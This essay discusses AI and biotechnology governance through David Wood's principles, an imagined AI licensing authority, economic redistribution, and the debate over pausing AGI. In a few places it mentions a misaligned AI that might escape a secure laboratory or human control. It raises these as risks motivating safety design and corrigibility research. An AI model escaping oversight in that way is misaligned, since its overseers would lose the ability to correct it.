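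| Governance (8) | Who may hold power, and who checks them? | Hold power accountable; expect it to resist; renew the foundations of accountability; anticipate failed incentives; follow fair procedures; decide locally where possible; keep institutions diverse; keep technology under human correction |
| Caution (7) | How should people act when harm could be serious or irreversible? | Apply precaution proportionately; count the cost of inaction; take tail risks seriously; demand stronger evidence where catastrophe is possible; design safety in; prefer reversible steps; avoid lock-in |

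Wood's July version had 28 principles in three groups. In September he divided the longest group, on power and risk, into Governance and Caution. He added principles on failed incentives and the cost of inaction, gave safe design a separate principle, and merged a warning about irreversible concentrations of power into the principle on evidence of safety. He also changed "Reduce trust in sources of disinformation" to "Make trust responsive to track record", and now warns that no institution, expert community or majority is an infallible judge of truth. The change matters for any body with power to stop research, because such a body could easily have used the old wording to dismiss its critics.

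Wood counted the September version as his third attempt. He had derived the July list from the essay "Building a Spiral of Trust for Emerging Technologies", and London Futurists included an article titled "Spiral of Trust" on its website for the September conference.

### How much caution, and about what

Wood wants caution to increase with the scale of a possible harm, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain people are about it. He rejects both "move fast and break things" and "ban anything uncertain". Carrico's proportionate principle of 2005 tied the burden of justification to the scientific consensus about how grave a risk was. Wood's version still works where there is no consensus, because he treats uncertainty as a reason to check more carefully. Its weakness is that anyone can claim to be uncertain, so a regulator that wanted to stop a project could point to doubts that no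 experiment would remove.

The new principle on inaction guards against this. Wood asks decision-makers to compare the realistic alternatives, including delay and modification, and not to assume that the status quo is harmless. Suppose a six-month halt to an AI project would delay medical advances that could have saved 500,000 lives. In a world of eight billion people, the halt saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 16,000, and counting future generations would lower that threshold much further. Two people who estimate the reduction at 1 in 100 and 1 in a million would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same principle. Wood would have both of them publish their probabilities and be judged on their past forecasts, which helps only if they have forecast something comparable.

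He also warns against relying on very small numbers, since the calculation behind them may be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something, in which case the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. This exceeds Compton's wartime limit of three in a million, which the engineers' own figure would have met.

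Wood is also concerned about fat tails, where extreme events happen much more often than ordinary fluctuations would suggest. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, in which hidden dependencies among institutions amplified the damage. He wants societies to preserve several institutions, technical designs and methods of analysis, so that one error doesn't spread through the whole system. If three independent laboratories each overlook a dangerous flaw one time in ten, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. But if they rely on the same test, they will overlook the same flaws, and the chance goes back to one in ten.

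Wood considers ordinary product testing and later correction inadequate where a failure could do irreversible harm to civilisation. He thinks the burden of demonstrating safety should increase with the size of the possible catastrophe. Some things may be too dangerous to test, because an engineered pathogen or a misaligned AI could escape from a supposedly secure laboratory during the test. He therefore wants developers to follow his slogan, "Don't make technology safe; make safe technology", by building safety in from the outset, where others can see it, and only then submitting the result to independent testing.

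Taken literally, this principle would rule out the way companies now build large AI models. They train a model and then learn much of what it can do by testing it, which is close to the process that Wood says people should not accept where the result could be ruin. His phrase "as far as possible" allows some leeway. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes a proposal in the spirit of his principle. It proposes that developers design AI models whose overriding objective is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. This is a vision for research, so a regulator could not yet require it.

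AI researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets its designated controllers correct it. Wood applies the word much more widely, to beliefs that people revise in light of evidence, institutions they reform after experience, and technologies they can alter or withdraw. He also applies it to his own principles. An AI that faithfully obeyed a junta would be corrigible in the researchers' sense if the junta were its designated controller. Wood's wider meaning covers this case, and he says human control is not enough if it is concentrated "in unaccountable hands".

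When people know little and a mistake would be serious, Wood prefers steps that they can monitor, halt or undo. He is especially wary of releasing information and capabilities that nobody can recall once they have spread, such as a finished AI model. His principle on lock-in applies the same caution to institutions, values and distributions of power, which later generations should be able to escape. Subsidiarity means making decisions at the most local level that can handle them. A hospital would choose its own scheduling software, while research on a pathogen that could start a pandemic would need international rules.

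### The spiral of trust

These standards have no effect until someone with power over technology submits to them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill advised starting by being trustworthy, then giving others good evidence of it, and the World Economic Forum's *6 ways tech can earn our trust* (2017) repeated her advice. An earlier research project, TigTech's *Trust and Tech Governance*, applied similar advice to regulators after finding that people paid attention to public trust in new technologies but almost entirely overlooked whether the governance of those technologies deserved trust. Wood also describes how a weak institution could use the trust it has earned to gain authority over much stronger ones.

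The process starts when people with different outlooks agree on some principles and some procedures for checking one another, without assuming that everyone is already trustworthy. They then build an institution that deserves trust for a narrow task. For AI, this might be a small office that collects companies' accident reports and publishes the figures. Next, the office needs enough legitimacy and leverage to influence more powerful organisations, which it might gain if insurers refused to cover companies that did not report. It can then scrutinise more powerful systems, perhaps by testing models before release. If the evidence shows that it has done this well, governments extend its authority to compulsory inspections, and later perhaps to temporary halts.

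Wood wants the trust to remain "warranted, bounded, contestable, and revisable" at every stage. An office that concealed an accident should lose some of that trust, along with the powers that depend on it. He doesn't explain how governments would take those powers back. They could set the terms in advance, for instance by having inspection powers lapse after five years unless a majority of members vote to renew them. Wood's gradual approach may come partly from software development. In a 2014 post about Symbian, once the leading smartphone operating system, he credited its success partly to regular deliveries against an incremental plan and regular improvements to its architecture.

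The spiral could easily be too slow. Wood thinks significantly more powerful technology may arrive within a few years, and a good record takes time to build. A short record is also weak evidence. If each project the office approved had a 1% risk of a serious accident, there would be an 82% chance of no serious accidents in twenty projects. If the risk were 5%, the chance would still be 36%. Projects the office stopped would provide even less evidence, since nobody would find out what they would have done. The office could partly address this by publishing predictions that others can check, such as what a model will be able to do after another month of training.

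In July, Wood distinguished the problem of designing institutions that deserve trust from the problem of giving them enough power that the strongest actors cannot opt out. The spiral addresses the first problem better than the second. He accepts that ethical agreement cannot replace power, and he looks to social movements and coalitions of states to supply that power.

### Testing an imagined AI authority

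In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (Wood, 2025), he praised a new book by his colleague Jerome Glenn, director of the Millennium Project, on how the world should govern the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An invented authority, which Wood has not proposed, can show what his later tests would require of an institution governing this transition.

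Suppose thirty countries, including those with the largest AI companies, create an authority that can order a company to stop training a model. A company needs a licence to train a model above a fixed amount of computing, and has to explain beforehand why the model will be safe. National regulators handle smaller training runs. Three separate laboratories examine each large model at intervals during training. Any one of them can stop training for 30 days, but a longer halt requires two to agree, with published reasons and a right of appeal to independent judges. Member states can dismiss the director, and the authority closes after ten years unless they renew it.

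Many of Wood's principles support one another here. Publishing reasons is part of a fair procedure and lets outside experts find mistakes in the evidence for a halt. Protecting whistleblowers helps the authority learn of dangerous projects and helps everyone else learn of misconduct at the authority. Leaving smaller models to national regulators respects subsidiarity and keeps the authority small enough to supervise.

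The short halt is also proportionate. Suppose each of the three laboratories misses a dangerous model one time in ten and raises a false alarm about a safe model one time in twenty, and that their errors are independent. If any one laboratory can stop the work, they will miss 1 dangerous model in 1,000 but interrupt about 14% of the safe ones. If two have to agree, they will miss 2.8% of the dangerous models and interrupt fewer than 1% of the safe ones. Letting one laboratory stop the work is reasonable when a false alarm delays work by a month, but requiring two to agree is reasonable when a false alarm could ruin a company.

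But a dangerous model that only one laboratory recognises will go back into training after 30 days. The authority's real failure rate is therefore 2.8%, which is very high if a failure could be catastrophic. Wood's principle on the burden of proof suggests that the company should have to satisfy all three laboratories before it resumes. About one safe project in seven would then stay stopped, perhaps for good, and the halt would be harder to accept because it would no longer be reversible.

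The burden of proof applies to the authority as well. In September, Wood made two demands. Developers need stronger evidence of safety when the harm could be civilisation-wide, and anyone proposing an arrangement that would be extremely difficult to challenge, reverse or escape faces "an exceptionally high burden of proof". A weak authority easily satisfies the second demand but can't enforce the first. If members can leave at three months' notice, one could leave just as one of its companies is about to build something the others fear. But an authority that no member can ever leave is itself a form of lock-in. The members might compromise on two years' notice, with inspections continuing until the end. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly a country could train a dangerous model after leaving, which nobody will know when the members sign.

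Wood's preference for diverse institutions suits the laboratories but not the final decision. If two authorities could grant licences, companies would apply to the more lenient one. The authority can therefore take advice from many sources but has to give a single verdict, and a mistake in that verdict affects every member. Openness also has limits. If a laboratory stops a model because it has produced workable instructions for a weapon, publishing the full reasons would spread information that nobody can take back. The judges could examine the evidence in private, but the public would then have to trust them, as under Hughes's publication controls.

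Timing is also a problem. An authority that can halt training from its first day has skipped the spiral, because it has no record to justify that power, but one that earns the power gradually may not have it when it is first needed. Wood noted a version of this problem in July, as a tension between checking predictions before acting and renewing institutions while they can still act.

### Judgement without an order of priority

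One objection is that thirty unranked principles can support opposite decisions. In the imagined case, the company could cite the harm from inaction as a reason to resume training, the laboratory that objected could cite tail risks, and both would have read Wood correctly. A cynical official could also choose an outcome first and then look for a principle to support it.

Wood says that the principles are "not an algorithm" and that no set of principles can replace wise judgement. When they conflict, he wants decision-makers to say so openly, explain which considerations they gave more weight and why, remain open to challenge, and, where possible, leave room to correct the decision later. If the principles had a fixed order with preventing catastrophe first, the slightest possibility of catastrophe would override fairness and freedom, which is also a problem with Hughes's argument for a global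 regulator.

This reply works for most decisions. An authority that halted a project without giving reasons, or whose judges secretly held shares in a rival company, would fail however the principles were weighted. Several of the principles are definite enough for a reader to check against a charter, but others need so much interpretation that two careful people might never agree on how to apply them.

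In July Wood asked readers which principle they most disagreed with and which felt too vague, and in September he proposed checklists, case studies and small pilots whose organisers would report openly on what failed. A useful pilot would give the same difficult case to several panels that could not confer. If half approved the project and half stopped it, Wood would know that his principles need a ranking, or at least agreed thresholds.

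Even then, his reply is weakest where both mistakes would be permanent. Preserving the chance to correct mistakes later usually works as a tiebreaker, because it favours a temporary halt over an irrevocable release. But it cannot settle a choice between allowing a model that might escape human control and creating an authority that might never give up its powers. Someone has to judge which error is worse and which is more likely, and this again raises the question of who should govern.

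## Sharing ownership and income as a condition of good governance

An authority that passed all of Wood's tests would still need money, expert staff and enough political backing to make powerful companies obey it. Technoprogressives fear that automation will take these away, so Hughes and Wood put basic incomes and public wealth funds in the same programme as controls on dangerous technology, although a person could easily support one and oppose the other.

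### From lost wages to weak regulators

Wood makes most of the argument in his two 2026 essays on his blog, dw2. Workers have some power over employers and governments because both depend on their labour. If machines can do the work, large parts of the population lose that power, and income moves from workers to the owners of the machines. In September, he warned that this could undermine "the tax basis which has supported governance actions". Public bodies with less money may then lose their experts to the companies they oversee, or come to rely on those companies for funding. The owners have more to spend on lobbying and lawyers, and Wood expects them to do so because he assumes that powerful people resist accountability. Eventually, a company could build something dangerous without any public body being strong enough to stop it.

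In a hypothetical country, the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and dividends, at 15%. If automation raises output by a tenth but cuts workers' share of it from 60% to 45%, tax revenue shrinks slightly.

| Invented figures, in billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Wages | 600 | 495 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 605 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 148.5 |
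| Tax on capital (15%) | 60 | 90.75 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 239.25 |

The country is 10% richer, but its government has slightly less money, probably at a time when more people need support. To collect 24% of output again, the government would have to raise the tax on capital from 15% to about 19%. The increase looks modest, but the owners of capital now have more income to spend on opposing it.

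However, regulators cost little. If the country's AI inspectorate costs 0.5 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% on income from capital would more than cover it. Falling revenue would hurt hospitals and pensions long before it made inspectors unaffordable. The more likely threat is that the companies persuade the legislature to weaken the inspectorate. Wood's argument about political power is therefore stronger than the one about tax.

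He also thinks governments should create new sources of revenue and countervailing power (organised power able to check a dominant firm or state) while they still have the authority to do so. He wants each proposal to specify who will act, who will pay and what will overcome resistance, because nobody in particular is responsible for a duty assigned to "society".

### Hughes's programme and AI as a public utility

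Hughes wrote his economic programme, IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. He argues that social democrats adopted free-market policies as they came to depend on middle-class voters, and so lost blue-collar workers to the far right. He proposes winning those workers back with progressive taxes, universal public services and antitrust action.

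He also wants a universal basic income, small at first and growing as automation spreads. He would keep helping people find work through training and public investment, and would give workers more say over how employers automate their jobs. But he accepts that stronger labour rights will speed up automation, presumably because they make workers more expensive, and sees this as another reason for a basic income. The payment could help a regulator a little, since a laboratory technician with a guaranteed income risks less by reporting a dangerous experiment. But it would not restore the power to strike, and people who depended on it would have to defend it at every election.

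Antitrust has mixed effects on safety. Three medium-sized AI companies have less influence over a government than one giant, and a regulator can compare what they report. But they may also race one another at the expense of safety. Breaking up a company would therefore help most where common safety rules already applied to the resulting companies.

Hughes wants governments to experiment with public ownership of the most powerful AI models, or with treating the companies that make them as public utilities. He reasons that developers built these models on the work of billions of people, who deserve some control over the models and a share of the profits. A utility, such as an electricity company, typically has to serve everyone in its area at prices that a public commission approves, and to open its accounts to that commission. Hughes does not work out the details for AI, but a similar commission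 could learn what a company was building, what it cost and who was buying it, which would be useful to a safety regulator.

In a 2026 talk, Hughes also called for "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to computing power for AI. But the duty to serve everyone is harder to transfer to AI, because the models are dual-use and an AI utility would need the right to refuse some requests and some customers. Public ownership would also give the government a financial reason to overlook an AI company's failings. Separating the inspectors from the ministry that holds the shares would reduce this conflict of interest, though both would still answer to the same government.

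The last part of the programme is faster public building, an idea Hughes takes from the "abundance" Democrats, who want to remove rules that obstruct housing and infrastructure. He cites California's failure to build high-speed rail and argues that voters who see democracies fail to build anything become more willing to support strongmen. If he is right, a government that delivers trains and homes may also find it easier to win consent for a new regulator. But the AI industry also has an interest in faster construction, so some of Hughes's allies on housing may oppose him on AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* describes how a former lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle launched a centrist political group and aligned it with the abundance agenda.

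### Wood's options for ownership, tax and funding

In July, Wood offered five groups of ideas and said that no single mechanism was likely to be enough. The most distinctive is predistribution, shaping who owns and controls a technology before the gains arrive, through bargaining rights, intellectual-property rules, access to infrastructure or public stakes in innovation. Ordinary redistribution taxes the winners afterwards, when they have the money to resist. A government that helps to pay for a data centre could, for instance, secure shares and inspection rights in the original contract, while the company still needs the money.

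Broad ownership of capital could take the form of public wealth funds, pension funds or a capital grant for every citizen. Suppose a public fund in the invented country had owned a tenth of all capital from the start and paid no tax on its income. Total public revenue, including that income, would have risen from 274 billion to about 291 billion as automation advanced. The fund protects the budget because its income rises when wages fall. The government would still have had to find the money to buy the assets, or take them.

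In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest American AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an independent commission would manage the shares for the public. The Center Square reported that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, and that critics expected companies to move abroad. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the $7 trillion fund. If share prices halved, the same payment would take almost 10%.

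This gives voters a financial interest in the companies' success. If a regulator halts a dangerous project and the shares fall, everyone's payment is at risk, so public ownership could make the halt less popular. Public ownership could also make the companies safer. Sanders wants the public to influence company decisions, and a commission holding half the votes could insist on safety work that other shareholders would refuse to fund. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the commission's members have a duty to maximise the fund's income.

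Wood's ideas for renewing the tax base include taxes on monopoly profits, capital gains, land and the use of scarce computing power. The tax on computing would also help safety inspectors, though he does not mention this. To collect it, officials would have to know who owned the chips and how much each owner used them, and inspectors need much the same information to find large training runs.

He also suggests new organisations, such as data unions, professional associations with enforceable standards, and public-interest computing centres. These could support a regulator. For example, an association might expel an engineer who concealed a dangerous test result, and a public computing centre would let university researchers check a company's safety claims without using the company's computers. These groups could also press a timid regulator to act. He also proposes coalitions of states that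 still have enough market power to bargain with the companies.

Protected funding helps a regulator most directly. Wood's examples are endowments, legally required levies, earmarked taxes and budgets fixed for several years. A levy on AI companies resembles the tax on risky technologies in Hughes's 2007 plan, but a regulator funded by it loses income whenever it stops a profitable project. An endowment avoids this problem. At a 4% annual return, the inspectorate costing 0.5 billion a year would need an endowment of 12.5 billion. But legislators could no longer discipline a bad regulator by cutting its budget, so they would need another way, such as the power to dismiss its director.

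### What the warning signs show in 2026

Wood listed signs that the economic basis of good government is weakening, so that his claim of urgency could be tested. He wanted forecasts and thresholds for these signs but did not set any, so the figures can show a trend but not whether it has become dangerous.

Labour's share of income is falling in the United States. Workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to a preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, output rose 2.3% while hours worked rose 0.2%, and output per hour grew about twice as fast as real hourly pay. This fits Wood's warning, but AI may not be the main cause. The share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes partly to weaker unions and globalisation.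 Productivity has also grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. The cause makes little difference to a finance ministry already losing wage taxes, but it is very important for predicting whether the decline will speed up.

The evidence on entry-level hiring points more directly to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines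 were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

The same study found no widespread job losses. Employment in its sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The gap for young workers shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo instead blames a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). Employment across the wealthy countries that belong to the OECD was still at historic highs this year, though its growth had slowed (OECD, 2026).

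Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use probably less than half of the world total. Concentrated ownership could make regulation easier, because five owners could report on many tenants, but it also gives those owners more influence in debates over what they should have to report.

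Wood's remaining signs include public revenue, regulators' staffing and public bodies' dependence on money from the companies they govern. These matter most for his argument, because a country could have a low labour share and still have well-paid, independent inspectors. He gave no measures for them, but useful ones might be the number of inspectors who leave each year to join AI companies and the share of safety testing those companies pay for.

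### The cost in political allies

Someone can fear an engineered pandemic and still oppose a basic income. If the safety movement demands both laboratory inspections and a basic income, it may lose conservatives and business owners who would have supported inspections alone. Companies can also attack the basic income as socialism and ignore the safety case.

Hughes has supplied some of the evidence for this objection. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he predicted that attitudes to technology would form a new political division, cutting across left and right. He gave up that prediction in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (Hughes, 2020), which concluded that the culture wars had absorbed these disputes. Safety measures can become partisan, as masks did during the Covid pandemic. He still thought redistribution would widen the coalition. Only 19% of Americans without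 a college degree believed that automation had helped workers, compared with 38% of those with postgraduate education, and he argued that the doubters would remain hostile to new technology unless they received a share of the gains. But he admitted that when Britain's Labour Party moved left under Jeremy Corbyn, blue-collar conservatives mostly stayed with the populist right.

Hughes's precedent for combining the two causes is the Green New Deal, a set of American proposals that joined cuts in emissions to jobs and social spending. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021), he admired it for promising people a more prosperous future as well as a safer one. Congress never passed it. Democrats passed large climate subsidies in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of them back three years later. A safety regulator could not work well if each change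 of government changed its powers.

Some economic demands do attract conservatives. In March 2026, faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations issued a joint declaration on AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute. According to i-SCOOP, the declaration opposes AI monopolies and bailouts for AI companies, and calls for the gains to reach more people than the owners of capital and computing power. These positions cover much of the technoprogressive diagnosis, although signing a declaration is much easier than voting for a tax. AP reported that Donald Trump and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had also shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI. Sanders's much stronger version had no official cosponsors when Fortune (2026) interviewed him in June.

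Technoprogressives can reply that companies that would lose money from safety rules will resist them even if economic reform is left out. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, described an order by Trump that let the attorney general sue states over their AI laws and told federal agencies to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. Yet his administration also tightened the rules on DNA synthesis in November 2026, without economic reform. Suppliers of synthetic DNA are far smaller than AI companies, and many already screened their orders. The contrast fits the view that unequal power obstructs safety, though two cases are too few to establish it.

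Even if the reply is right, it supports some parts of the programme much more strongly than others. Protected funding, limits on monopoly and a tax that requires officials to count chips all strengthen a regulator directly, and a conservative could vote for them without accepting a basic income. A package of only these measures would be easier to pass but perhaps harder to keep in place. Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse, and AI companies that remained as rich as before would have strong reason to seek the same outcome for the chip tax.

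## The case for banning or pausing dangerous technologies

Taxes, inspectors and public shareholdings would all let companies and laboratories continue dangerous work under supervision. Bill Joy thought supervision was bound to fail for a few technologies, so people should stop working on them. Technoprogressives rejected his conclusion for most of the movement's history, but by late 2024 Wood favoured a temporary halt to dangerous AI work.

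### Joy's reasons for stopping

In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with what he expected from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear bombs required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large programmes. Joy believed that anyone with the right knowledge could misuse the new technologies without a large facility or scarce materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would magnify the destruction because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can keep copying itself.

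The number of people able to cause a disaster matters as much as how careful each of them is. Suppose five governments hold a weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 0.5% a year. If 10,000 laboratories can do the same damage, and each is a hundred times safer than a government, the combined risk is about 9.5% a year.

Joy also argued that rules would come too late, because ideas can't be locked up like uranium. People can copy them freely, and nobody can recall them once they are out. He did not trust defences either. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, with tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack living things, as an immune system does in autoimmune disease. For Joy, that left relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit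 of certain kinds of knowledge".

He did not want to abandon whole sciences, and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good if its developers took care. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States would have spent a fortune creating weapons that its enemies could then copy cheaply. This is still a good argument for restraint by whoever leads in any technology that is expensive to invent and cheap to copy.

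The precedent also shows how a ban can fail. Hughes pointed out that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 convention. Joy acknowledged that verification would be hard, and hardest where forbidden work resembled legitimate work, as it usually does in biology. He hoped for inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

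Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought machines able to build things atom by atom were quite likely within twenty years, and they have not arrived. Nor has any small group caused mass destruction with an engineered organism. But he expected enough computing power for human-level machines by about 2030, which looks much more reasonable now than it did to many of his readers.

### Hughes's four replies

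Ray Kurzweil answered Joy within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), which held that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Hughes's 2007 chapter gave a fuller answer that did not depend on inevitability, setting out four reasons for rejecting a ban. All four work well against permanent renunciation, but they do not necessarily apply to a narrow or temporary halt.

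His political argument was that governments will not prohibit technologies with large peaceful benefits. They never banned nuclear technology outright, because they wanted nuclear power. The progress they did make came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the safety of peaceful uses and looks for weapons programmes. In the talks on biological weapons, developing countries likewise insisted on getting help with peaceful biotechnology.

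But this history supports a partial ban. The agency's inspectors can look for weapons only because most governments have agreed not to build them. A ban on enhancing the deadliest viruses would leave nearly all of medicine unaffected. Dangerous AI capabilities are harder to ban separately from useful ones, because training a more capable general model makes it better at both chemistry homework and weapons design. Halting the development of more capable models would give up some benefits, although people could keep using the models they already have.

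Hughes's argument about defence holds up better. Researchers need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines, antibiotics and detectors, and countries that obey a ban would be helpless against those that cheat. A narrow ban can permit work on existing pathogens and forbid people to create worse ones, but a researcher may not know how to detect a modified virus without making something like it. The argument is strong for today's AI systems but weak for superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all of humanity combined, because a country that cannot control its own superintelligence cannot rely on it for defence against anyone else's.

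He also observed that nature threatens people with pandemics, asteroids and abrupt climate change, and that new technology could protect them. This protection matters a great deal over centuries, but much less during a short halt. If natural disasters had a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity, people would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. The true risk is probably far lower. At 1 in 100,000 a year, a ten-year halt would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of natural extinction if the halted technology would have removed that danger completely, and less if it would not. Natural pandemics that kill millions are much more likely than extinction, so a halt should exempt research that helps against them.

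The last reply is that renouncing a technology means losing its benefits. Hughes thought that research on ageing could save billions of lives this century, and that over decades renunciation might be the riskier course. Unlike the argument about natural extinction, this one applies even to a short pause. *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, February 2026) describes how advocates of speed use it. They argue that about 100,000 people die of ageing every day, so each day's delay to a superintelligence that could cure ageing means 100,000 more deaths. On that assumption, a one-year pause would lose 36.5 million lives. In a world of eight billion people, it would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 220 to save as many lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

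Wood answers that scientists could defeat ageing with biotechnology and existing AI. He wants to combine several treatments that repair cellular damage and test them on middle-aged mice, aiming to at least double their remaining lifespan. If this worked, he thinks, people would feel less need to gamble on superintelligence. A first experiment with four treatments fell short of the goal, and a larger one with eight is in its pilot phase. Wood is the part-time executive director of the foundation that runs these experiments, and his essay asks for donations to it. He may be right that there is a third option, but nobody has yet demonstrated it, even in mice.

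### How hope and dread distort the estimates

All these calculations depend on an estimate of the danger, and Hughes thought such estimates were prone to an old error. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he compared forecasts about technology with millennialism, the belief that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He found the pattern in Christianity, Buddhism, revolutionary Marxism and writing about the Singularity. Kurzweil's followers expected early adopters to join the machines while everyone else fell behind, much as some Christians expect God to carry off the righteous. Hughes treated Joy as the pessimistic counterpart. Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and when, and disagreed mainly about the outcome.

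Hughes listed four errors. People can be too confident of utopia or too certain of doom. They can also be fatalists, who think human action makes no difference, or messianists, who think one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. Hughes thought all four errors led people to underestimate ordinary politics, in which large numbers of people organise and change what governments do. Impatience with politics can also make authoritarian leaders or violence seem attractive.

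Fear can also lead governments to spend money on the wrong threats. Hughes argued that after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration concentrated on bioterrorism and neglected natural pandemics, which were more likely and more lethal. But fear had also been useful. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious problems occurred that day. Many analysts credited the repairs, though economists still disagreed about whether the spending had been necessary. Successful precautions often leave people unsure whether they were needed, and a successful pause on a technology would do the same.

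Some evidence now suggests that beliefs about the end of the world affect policy preferences. A third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common*. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reported that people who thought divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. This fits what Hughes wrote about fatalism, although he was mostly concerned with people who put their faith in technology.

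Hughes's diagnosis cannot settle whether a particular fear is exaggerated. He said that dread was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His list is more useful for checking one's own reasoning. Someone who wants a pause should ask whether the evidence supports near-certain doom, and someone who calls a pause impossible should ask whether that conclusion comes from evidence or from their mood. A company that considers itself the only safe builder of superintelligence should probably ask whether that belief is messianic.

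### Wood puts the pause first

In the August 2025 post on dw2 that praised Jerome Glenn's book on governing AGI, Wood wrote that he now thought it more urgent to pause the development of any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI than to work out how to govern AGI as it arrived. He wanted the pause to last until the world could justifiably be "highly confident" that any AGI built afterwards would be beneficial. He put the chance of such a pause at about two-thirds, but stressed that this was a ballpark figure.

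He soon added a reason closer to the movement's economic concerns. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, Wood (2025) warned that the few owners of near-AGI systems could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain, even if the systems followed instructions exactly. If so, solving the technical control problem would not be enough to end a pause safely.

Hughes has not made the same move. In 2007 he called relinquishment "quixotic", and his institute's podcast hosts dismissed opposition to AI as Luddite in April 2026. But his statement in October that he opposed creating alien machine minds is hard to reconcile with letting companies keep trying to create them. Wood has returned to the design of institutions. He opened his July 2026 essay on dw2 by asking how society could constrain its most reckless members, and in February he still supported "selective AI pauses". Technoprogressives therefore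 disagree mostly about what to do first and how much AI development a halt should cover.

Wood's comparison of the two strategies, in shortened form, runs as follows.

| | Govern AGI development | Pause AGI development |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Set global rules and monitor companies while they build | Enforce a temporary halt until developers can assure safety |
| What has to be true | Rules keep pace with AI, and inspectors can check compliance | Political will can sustain a halt, and governments can slow technical progress |
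| Main benefit | People enjoy the gains sooner | Researchers get more time to make AGI safe |
| Main danger | Rules are too slow or weak, and rivals keep racing | Some developers defect, or the halt drags on and a black market grows |
| Wood's precedents | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Montreal Protocol, financial regulation | Nuclear test bans, moratoria on human cloning research, the end of the Apollo programme |

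A pause is itself a form of governance and needs much the same treaties and inspectors as supervised development. The historical precedents also don't fit neatly into either category. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is closer to a ban than to supervised development. The United States wound down Apollo to save money after it had won the race to the moon, so that case offers little evidence about stopping a race that nobody has won.

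Wood thinks five steps are needed to reach a pause. First, people have to understand that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe within decades or even years. Second, governments need to identify bottlenecks in AI production, such as the few companies that supply the most advanced chips. Third, they need ways to check compliance, including independent auditors and tamper-proof remote shut-down switches. Fourth, the public has to see that safer AI can still deliver most of the promised benefits. Fifth, governments should be ready to start with a simple agreement among a few countries and strengthen it later.

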